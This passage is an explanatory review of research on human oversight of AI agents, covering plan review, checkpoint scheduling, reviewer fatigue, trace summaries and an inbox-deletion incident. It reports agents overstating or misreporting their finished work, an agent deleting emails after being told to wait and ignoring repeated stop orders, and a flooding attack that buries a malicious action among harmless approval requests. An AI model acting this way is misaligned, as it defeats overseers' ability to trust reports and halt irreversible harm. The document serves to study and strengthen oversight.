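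Suppose the company has changed auditors and its address book still lists both firms. At step 4, the agent picks the old one. The plan was correct, but "the auditor" doesn't specify an address, and the agent chose one after the user had approved the plan. A wrong file path can arise in the same way. If a folder of draft invoices sits next to the final ones, "this quarter's invoices" could mean either, and the user finds out which the agent chose only when it opens one.

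The agent could look up the address and the folder before drafting the plan and show both to the user. The user could then notice the old auditor's address, but the email would still need its own approval prompt once report.csv exists.

Exact details can also go out of date. Magentic-UI lets users save a plan and run it again. If a saved plan had the old auditor's address, the agent would keep sending reports there, and a user who had accepted the plan every quarter might not reread it.

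### What a reviewable plan needs

A plan would be easier to judge if it included the six items below. Most are still proposals. Researchers have tried some parts but haven't reported how often reviewers using them catch bad plans.

| Item | Example in the invoice task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Send totals only, never the raw rows | Partly tested: people edited steps in Magentic-UI and Plan-Then-Execute, but neither tested a separate statement of limits |
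| Resources touched | The invoice folder, report.csv and the auditor's address | Proposed for plans; Hossain and colleagues tested exact details in approval prompts |
| Irreversible steps | Sending the email | Proposed for plans; Magentic-UI flags such actions during the run |
| Assumptions | "The auditor" means the new firm | Proposed; Magentic-UI asks questions when a request seems unclear |
| Estimated cost | Model charges and expected running time | Proposed |
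| Notice of departure | An alert if the agent picks another address | Partly tested: users tried Magentic-UI's approval of new plans, but not alerts for changes within a step |

In the Magentic-UI study, the agent looked up aquarium prices for one participant on the assumption that they didn't live in Washington State. If the plan had stated this assumption, the participant could have corrected it before the search. Five of the 12 participants wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and a list of assumptions in the plan could settle several such questions at once.

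A cost estimate could also help the user notice that a run may be failing. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its failed runs took a median of 237. A run that far exceeds its estimate is therefore worth checking, though some slow runs succeed.

Adding all this makes the plan longer, and some participants already found plans wordy. Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing becomes too much work as the number of steps grows. They suggest plans with several levels of detail, or marking the steps that need users' opinions so they can safely skip the others.

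Software can't reliably detect a departure from a vague step such as "find the invoices". If the accepted plan lists the folder, file and recipient in separate fields, the software can compare each tool call with those fields, then pause and alert the user when something doesn't match. Magentic-UI's list of allowed websites already works this way. The alert could show the accepted step next to the proposed change, since three participants asked for plan changes to be easier to see. It shouldn't appear for changes the user has just requested.

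This check would stop an email to the old auditor, but catching the raw invoice rows would still take the file's lineage.

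## When to ask: scheduling checks for a reviewer who tires

After a user accepts a plan, the agent still has to stop at some point so the user can check its work. If it stops after every step, the user might as well do the task alone, but if it stops only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

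In one experiment, people finished tasks 13.54% faster with a few checks scheduled during the run than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the extra checks. Scheduling checks to save time makes sense when the agent can redo a faulty step, but not when the step can't be undone, such as sending an email. The model used to schedule the checks treats every check as perfectly reliable, so it can't account for a reviewer who gets tired.

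### How people track down a mistake

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people give five tasks to existing agents. The tasks included planning a trip, editing a photo, and copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let them take over at any time, but six said they were still unsure when to look.

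Participants usually dealt with a mistake in four stages: confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing. In one case, an agent's log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who checks the finished booking confirms that the date is wrong, then diagnoses the mistake by reading forward from the first step to the calendar. They correct it by telling the agent which date to pick, then wait while the agent redoes everything from the calendar onwards.

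In 5 of the 40 runs, participants failed to identify a mistake. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong. For example, an agent might choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The other three were in Overcooked, a cooking video game. Participants could see that the dish had gone wrong but not where, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

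### The model's variables and formula

The model uses the following quantities:

- **p:** the chance that the agent gets a step wrong
- **c:** the time the user needs for one check
- **d:** the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- **f:** the time to explain a correction
- **r:** the time the agent needs to redo one step

Zhou and colleagues assume that a result is clearly right or wrong and that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong until somebody corrects it. They also assume that the user always judges a check correctly, so when a step passes, the user can treat every earlier step as correct.

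Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The full formula lets every step have its own values. With the same values throughout, as within each task of the experiment, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + (1 − p)^(j − i) · V(j) + Σ (1 − p)^(m − i − 1) · p · [(m − i) · d + f + (j − m + 1) · r + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j where the first mistake could be. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if all later checks are at the best points. The formula adds the time for the check to the remaining time if everything is right and the remaining time if something is wrong, with these two cases weighted by how likely they are.

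For example, suppose the user has verified step 2, the next check comes after step 6, and the first mistake is in step 4. The user checks step 6 and sees a problem (c), inspects steps 3 and 4 (2d), and explains the correction (f). The agent redoes steps 4, 5 and 6 (3r). Step 3 is now the last verified step, and the schedule continues from there.

An algorithm finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. It puts more checks where mistakes are more likely. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed checks more densely among steps 6 to 9, which failed 25% of the time, than among the other steps, which failed 5% or 10% of the time.

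A product could start with error rates from a benchmark and update them as the agent succeeds or fails. But if the user overlooks a mistake, the product would count that step as a success and wait longer before asking again.

### The experiment with 48 people

The main experiment used a simulated agent so that Zhou and colleagues could control its speed and mistakes. The 48 participants, from a university community, supervised it on an 8-step shopping task, a 12-step photo-editing task and a 16-step game of Overcooked. The schedules were based on error rates of 12.5%, 9% and 7% per step, respectively. At those rates, an agent would complete about a third of runs without a mistake.

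Each participant did every type of task twice with different content, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. Both runs contained a mistake in the same position. A seventh run had no mistake, so participants couldn't count on finding one.

| Runs compared | Change in completion time with checks during the run |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.54% (from 264.7 s to 228.9 s) |
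| Shopping | −17.44% |
| Photo editing | −7.46% |
| Overcooked | −15.64% |
| Early mistake | about −29% |
| Mistake in the middle | about −2% |
| Late mistake | +4.5% |

Thirty-nine participants preferred the checks during the run, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

The experiment compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end, so it shows that some checks along the way are better than none. It doesn't show that the model's timing is better than a simple rule such as "every four steps". Zhou and colleagues compared the model with other schedules only in simulation, where its schedule was slightly faster than the best schedule of randomly placed checks. The number of checks therefore seems to matter more than their position.

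The time comparison also appears to cover only the paired runs, all of which contained a mistake. When the agent makes no mistake, checks during the run only add time. The average saving across all runs would therefore be smaller than 13.54%, and could disappear with a reliable agent.

Most of the time saved was waiting time. Participants spent 78% of the average run watching a screen that read "Agent is working". A reviewer who does other work in the meantime loses less by waiting and more from each interruption, so the best schedule for them would have fewer checks.

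The results cover speed and preference but include no catch rate. Although 83% of participants agreed that the extra checks helped prevent harmful errors, this figure reflects their opinion.

### A simple rule for the interval

A simplified version of the model gives a rough interval between checks for a long task. This derivation is not from Zhou and colleagues. It ignores diagnosis at first and assumes that the user always notices a mistake at the next check.

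With a check every k steps, the cost of checking is c/k per step. A mistake occurs in a share p of steps, and the user finds it about k/2 steps later on average. The agent then has to redo those steps at a cost of r each, which adds p·r·k/2 per step:

cost per step ≈ c/k + p·r·k/2

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

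k = √(2c/(p·r))

If a check takes 20 seconds, redoing a step takes 10 seconds and the agent gets 5% of steps wrong, the interval k is √80, or about 9 steps. If the error rate is 0.5%, k is about 28. A tenfold drop in the error rate therefore makes the interval only about three times as long.

| Steps between checks | Cost per step at 5% errors | Cost per step at 0.5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 s | 20.0 s |
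| 3 | 7.4 s | 6.7 s |
| 9 | 4.5 s | 2.4 s |
| 28 | 7.7 s | 1.4 s |
| 100 | 25.2 s | 2.7 s |

The interval between checks doesn't need to be exact. At a 5% error rate, any interval from 5 to 16 steps takes at most about 18% more time than the best one. Adding 3 seconds of diagnosis per step, a value from Zhou and colleagues' photo-editing simulation, shortens the best interval only from 9 steps to 8.

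Zhou and colleagues assumed error rates from 2025, and better agents need fewer checks. In their simulation of a 16-step task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right needs only the check at the end. Tasks of that length would then no longer need the extra checks that participants liked, though those checks could still be worthwhile in a task of several hundred steps.

Companies often stop their agents sooner than this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Ten steps is close to the interval for a 5% error rate, but the companies may have chosen it for other reasons.

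### Steps that the agent can't redo

The rule works only if the only harm from finding a mistake late is lost time. Suppose the agent in the invoice task gets 0.5% of steps wrong, so the user checks every 28 steps, and the agent emails a file to the auditor at step 12. By the time the user checks, the auditor has the file. Redoing steps can't get it back, so no value of r in the formula makes sense. A better agent makes this worse, because the interval is longer and the check comes even later after the email. If an irreversible step could do serious harm, the user has to check it before the agent takes it, however rare errors are.

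Even a very reliable agent may need this check. If a leaked file loses the company 100 hours of work, a 20-second check that prevents the leak saves time on average unless the chance of a leak is below about 1 in 18,000. An agent might well beat that on ordinary emails. But its average error rate is a poor guide to its risk under attack, since planted instructions can target the step that does the most damage.

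Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is the only cost in their model and suggest adding money and risk. They also call for research on mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A designer could combine the two kinds of check by requiring one just before the agent sends the email and letting the algorithm schedule the others around it.

OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm before actions with real-world consequences, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes finer distinctions between actions. The user might approve a budget in advance for some and answer a separate request for others. The strictest class covers actions whose consequences nobody can recall or compensate for, such as a disclosure. The agent may take these actions only if a person authorises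 them.

Software can also make some local actions reversible, as YoloFS and the sealed container from Wu and colleagues do. The system in *Parallax* (2026) saves a copy of a file or database before the agent changes it, but still requires a person's approval before irreversible actions outside the system, such as sending an email.

Undoing an action can also become harder with time. *Can You Undo It?* reports tests in which an agent changed a document and a separate paragraph was edited afterward. One method of undoing the agent's change erased the later edit in all four trials, while two other methods preserved it. So even when an action is reversible, a long interval between checks can lead to the loss of later work, as well as the time needed to redo a few steps.

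Asking beforehand also gives the user information while it is still useful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests to cancel a record when more than one matched. When one model, Qwen3.5-27B, went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match in 63% of its final messages, which came after the cancellation. In those cases the agent had found the ambiguity, and asking first would have let the user resolve it.

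In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students' demand for confirmation appeared to depend on whether an action was irreversible and visible to others, as well as on how much was at stake. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which of these factors mattered most.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Requiring a check before every risky action can still produce a long queue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who becomes less attentive with each request and found that sending more requests can let more dangerous actions through.

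Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated person, so a lower threshold meant more requests.

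The simulated person's chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth request was:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the person's capacity, the number of requests they can review before their attention starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, they catch every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Their reliability then falls to 60% at the 45th request and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

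| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that went ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that went ahead when the person saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending everything means 125 requests, and the person reviews the last 60 at the lowest reliability. About 47 of the 83 dangerous actions go ahead. Sending 64% means 80 requests, only 15 of which come after reliability has reached its lowest level. About 35 dangerous actions go ahead, even though nobody reviewed some of them.

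If the reviewer were perfect and never tired, it would be best to send almost every action for review, because Turan counts missing one of the worst actions as 50 times as bad as making a needless request.

The damage comes from harmless requests that arrive before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk requests to the end of the queue wouldn't affect the earlier decisions. In Turan's model, sending more requests could then never make the outcome worse, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. A company could sort a queue of pending payments this way. Sorting is harder with a coding agent, which needs an answer before it can continue and can't predict what it will ask later.

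### Flooding the reviewer

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25. A cautious automated reviewer sent 88% of harmless actions to the person, so a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones was about the 45th request, and it got through 40% of the time. With a less cautious automated reviewer, which sent 26% of harmless actions to the person, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

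The less cautious reviewer is less safe than this suggests, because the simulation assumes that the malicious action always reaches the person. A higher threshold also lets more dangerous actions run without review. On Turan's 125 actions, the language model could send every dangerous action to the person only by sending nearly all the safe ones too. An attacker might therefore do better by making the malicious action look harmless than by flooding the queue.

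### What rests on human data

Turan states clearly that the fatigue results come from a simulation and calls for a study with people.

| Part of Turan's argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| Which actions are dangerous | One person's judgement |
| Risk scores | Actual output from a language model |
| How much reviewers disagree | Three language-model personas, not people |
| How attention falls | An assumed formula |
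| Success of flooding attacks | A simulation with the same formula |

The personas agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The most relaxed one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Real reviewers may disagree more or less than the personas did.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The system in that paper decides whether a person or an AI model should classify each image in a series. Its reviewers are also simulated, and their accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with a curve from a study of real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Turan's simulated reviewer declines far more steeply, losing 80 percentage points in 40 requests.

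The value of limiting a reviewer's workload depends heavily on how fast the reviewer tires. When Zhang and colleagues' simulated experts hardly tired, sharing the images between person and model was no more accurate than giving them all to one of the two. Likewise, the safety argument for limiting requests is weak if a reviewer's attention barely falls.

The largest human study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), analysed decisions by 360 experts on mammograms from more than a million women. Over the course of 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts kept finding cancers at the same rate. Their time per case fell from about 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. This suggests that faster approvals shouldn't be treated as proof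 of fatigue.

These experts had long training, chose their own breaks and knew that a miss could be fatal. A programmer who has to approve a command in the middle of other work is in a very different position. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which the number of cancers found fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, though harder cases may have come later in a session.

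*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists that found a larger change. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. These radiologists raised more false alarms later on, while the experts in the English screening programme raised fewer. Neither result matches Turan's reviewer, who approves dangerous actions increasingly often. Mou and colleagues also note that the decline need not be steady, since a radiologist may recover after lunch, whereas Turan's reviewer never recovers.

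The closest evidence on approval prompts themselves is that Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate later in a session, and even that compares different people. Turan's formula therefore shows that too many requests could make oversight less safe, but a designer can't use it to work out the limit.

### Saving attention for the step that matters

An unreliable reviewer also changes the best interval between checks. If the reviewer catches only half of the mistakes at each check, the rest remain until a later check, and the agent has more work to redo. Accounting for this in the simple rule shortens the interval at a 5% error rate from about 9 steps to about 5. But nearly twice as many checks would tire the reviewer sooner and make each check even less reliable.

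Reviewing selected cases can work better than reviewing everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which selective review caught about 15% more at the same 1% false alarm rate. Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%.

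In the invoice task, the agent could match all the invoices without asking, because matching changes nothing outside the agent's working files. It could then show the user one list of the invoices that didn't match, and later ask for approval to send the email, which would be the second request of the run. If the agent had asked about each invoice as it went, the email might have been the 60th request, when Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have only a 30% chance of catching a problem.

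## Traces and summaries: how reviewers find errors and miss them

A reviewer has to work out what an agent has done. The trace contains the details, but it can be very long, so many people start with a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of presenting traces in three small studies. With the final design, people who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner than with an ordinary trace. But they didn't judge results much more accurately, and when they missed an error they were more confident that they were right.

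### Errors in the ordinary trace

All three studies used Magentic-UI, whose ordinary trace shows a log of actions under each step, with short summaries and browser screenshots. The first study had twelve participants and appears to draw on the pizza, tuna recipe and aquarium sessions that Mozannar and colleagues describe.

Many results were wrong even though a person was supervising. Among runs that didn't hit time limits or technical faults, the pizza order was wrong in 1 of 9, the recipe list in 5 of 10 and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

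In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. An accurate summary of the log would have repeated the mistake, which only checking the cart would have revealed.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

The second study also had twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

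- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, in boxes joined by arrows
- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer must satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent made

The full trace was always available beside the summary.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
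|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

The designs were tested on different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the gap. The percentages for wrong answers are based on only about 23 judgements per design.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried them out. If the agent searches the right website but reads the wrong price, the flowchart looks the same as if it had read the right one. Other participants were reassured because the summary included evidence, though some of them hadn't opened all the screenshots.

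The specification had the opposite weakness. Some participants felt lost without the order of events, and people returned to the full trace eight times with this design, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant preferred the specification because it was the only design that showed what the agent had failed to find.

### Faster reviews and false confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption highlighted the matching text and screenshot in the trace.

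Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time for all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
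| Confidence when they found an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came from accepting two more correct answers.

With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the combined interface they were about equally sure of both. A company that rechecked only hesitant approvals would therefore have been more likely to find the mistakes with the ordinary trace.

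These results are tentative because people missed only 11 errors with each interface. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in false confidence ranges from almost no increase to a very large one. The interval for the time saved when people found an error includes zero, so the speed advantage is even less certain.

The ticks may help explain the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded there as met got a green tick. A reviewer could easily mistake the tick for an independent check. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

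All the participants worked for a large technology firm. Many redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. A real product would also need software to write the annotations, and that software would make mistakes.

### How a summary becomes opaque

A summary is opaque when the reader can't tell from it what happened. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with session records. Their cases illustrate four ways a summary can be opaque.

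A summary can omit relevant information. One agent ran a code check but kept only one line of the output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." The line shows that the check finished, but not that it found no errors. A later check found a formatting error.

An agent's summary can also present what the code was meant to do as what it did. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user got the same error after restarting.

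Merging several actions into one claim can hide an unfinished action. An agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in "7 locations", but in one of them it had only made the pop-up available to the code without displaying it.

Finally, the reader may be unable to trace a claim to the log. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". A health check had run, but on the previous version. A link to the check would have let the user see which version it covered.

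### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues call a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradict it or don't support it. They took one report from each coding session in a random sample and had 435 reports after screening. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained more than one. They don't state what share of individual claims was unfaithful, but the scores they publish for their automated detector imply about one in five.

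They also studied 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. That share could be different among claims nobody challenged, because users may notice a false "done" more readily than a wrong explanation. Users sent a median of three more messages to sort out an objection.

The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and the researchers don't present 37.2% as a rate for coding agents in general. The figure may be too low even for this sample, because claims the researchers couldn't check didn't count as unfaithful.

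Software can help with the checking. The detector, a language model guided by the researchers' list of common problems, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Without the list, the same model caught 60%. The researchers warn that their labels and the detector may share errors, and they haven't tested whether flagging claims helps people make better decisions.

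An error in an agent's trace doesn't always carry through to its report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis that includes points where the agent should not proceed. Experts examined 32 runs in which agents had mishandled such a point. In 17, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or a recommendation to take a disqualified action. In the other 15, the agent had left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable alternative. A reviewer therefore needs to know both which steps went wrong and which steps the final result depends on.

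### One log, two summaries

Here is an invented log for the invoice task, in a run where the agent prepares only totals:

| Entry | Recorded action | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the invoice folder | 42 invoices |
| 2 | Open the invoices | 41 opened, 1 unreadable |
| 3 | Match the invoices against payments | 38 matched, 3 without a payment |
| 4 | Add up the matched invoices and write totals.csv | File saved, total $184,200 |
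| 5 | Email totals.csv to the auditor | Message queued |

A misleading summary might read:

> All 42 invoices have been reconciled and the totals sent to the auditor.

This summary omits the unreadable invoice and describes the three unmatched ones as "reconciled". It also reports a queued message as sent and gives no entry numbers.

A checkable summary would be only slightly longer:

> **Result:** totals.csv gives $184,200 for 38 matched invoices (entries 3 and 4).
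>
> **Exceptions:** One invoice was unreadable (entry 2). Three have no matching payment (entry 3).
>
> **Not confirmed:** The email is queued, with no record of delivery (entry 5).

A reader can now see that the total is incomplete before the auditor relies on it. Yang and colleagues propose a similar format, in which reports name the file or version concerned, the conditions of any test, the supporting record and whatever remains unchecked. They haven't tested its effect on readers' decisions. The entries should also come from a separate recorder, as in the ledger designed by Hossain and colleagues.

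### Watching the agent work

Watching an agent live requires no summary, but it directs the viewer's attention to whatever the agent is doing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* measured this with 22 people and 16 tasks on imitation websites. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They could approve the agent's actions by letting a recording continue, or object by skipping it.

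Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The paper's text gives the number of improved tasks as 14, but its table shows that 10 improved, 4 stayed the same and 2 got worse. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could move a result by about nine percentage points.

The agent may be responsible for much of this success. In earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are a better test of what the person adds.

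| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced sharing of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervision seems to have helped with the first three, but most people still missed the hidden information and the unnecessary registration. They also often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. For example, they might stop the task because the agent hadn't scrolled through the terms and conditions. Stopping for reasons like this kept them safe, but it would also stop some harmless tasks.

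Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent chose or the one tab it opened. One participant later returned to a site and realised that the agent might have picked a smaller item than they wanted. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made its choices, which left them less attention for the page.

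People notice even less when they are trying to get a job done and have no reason to suspect the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with a secretly compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Beforehand, 75.3% were confident they could spot risks from AI.

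Nobody had asked these participants to act as security reviewers, and people assigned to look for problems would probably catch more. But in some scenarios, technical experts were more likely to be deceived. Li and colleagues attribute this to the experts trusting the agent's process over its content. People made the same mistake with the flowcharts.

Warnings had mixed effects. They often increased trust in the agent because people took them as a sign of openness. The most effective warnings interrupted the task and were easy to verify. In the invoice task, such a warning might stop the email from being sent and open report.csv at the raw rows.

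### Supervising many long-running agents

One person can't watch ten agents that each run for hours. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that shows each agent at its own desk in a cartoon office. A reviewer can open a desk to see that agent's run in four views: an activity feed, a timeline, a record of commands and a detailed technical log.

Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about finished runs, such as how long the agent had spent on something or which files it had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the existing dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the existing dashboard, though one very low score with the latter accounts for part of the difference. Participants also found AgentGUI less demanding.

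Zhao and colleagues gave participants specific questions and told them where to look. A reviewer checking for errors usually has neither, which may be why accuracy rose in this experiment but barely changed in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study. Participants also examined one finished run at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the dashboard helps someone supervise several agents at once.

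AgentGUI can also have a language model inspect an agent's work and send it back if something is missing. On a task with 15 required files, one inspection raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for a small model and from 92% to 98% for a larger one. This rate measured only whether the files existed, so their contents may have been wrong.

### Four layers of evidence

A reviewer needs the outcome first, then any exceptions, then links from each claim to its evidence, with the full log available underneath. In the invoice task, the outcome is the total in totals.csv and the exceptions are the four invoices missing from it.

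Exceptions should be prominent because people respond to visible failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on programming tasks. They readily recognised faulty code when it failed the checks, but they often missed defects that passed them, and did so confidently. A list of exceptions can include only problems that a check has detected, so an empty list doesn't prove the work is right.

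Reviewers need the full log to find problems that no check has flagged. In 72% of the failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A reviewer who knew where to look could have found the contradiction, provided the system kept the record.

| Layer | What researchers have tested | What remains uncertain |
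|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The specification had the highest catch rate of Grunde-McLaughlin's three summaries | Each summary had different tasks |
| Exceptions | People noticed failed code checks in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | No study here isolated the effect of a list of exceptions |
| Linked evidence | Links came with faster error finding and more false confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study; Hossain's linked ledger had fewer unsafe approvals than a plain log | Both interfaces changed several things at once, and neither clearly improved the catch rate |
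| Full log | People found facts faster with AgentGUI's four views | Participants knew what to look for |

Grunde-McLaughlin's combined interface included all four layers in some form, yet reviewers still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. The obvious next experiment is to keep its layout but base the ticks on an independent check of the result, and show a question mark where no check exists. In the pizza order, the interface would count the items in the cart before ticking the requirement.

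## The deleted inbox: confirmation, stopping and recovery

In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta asked an AI agent which of her emails it would delete and told it to wait for her approval. The agent began deleting them anyway. She sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, then ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down. Her request for confirmation and her orders to stop were only text in a conversation, which an agent can lose or ignore. Software can enforce both and keep deletions reversible for a while.

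### What happened

The researcher was Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars, on a Mac mini and sending it instructions through a messaging app. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox".

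Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts on X from 23 February. She had told OpenClaw to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear the inbox. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going until she reached the Mac mini and ended its processes.

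All of this comes from Yue, but her screenshot supports much of it. Accounts differ on how much was lost. Windows Central reports hundreds of emails, while Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes the agent wiping the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. None of these accounts mentions whether Yue recovered her emails, though she may well have been able to if the agent only moved them to the trash.

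The cause is partly inferred. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the conversation and every email the agent opens. When the space fills up, the software replaces older material with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. That fits the agent's weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox, but none of the accounts includes the summary. Yue wasn't certain of the full cause either. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed something.

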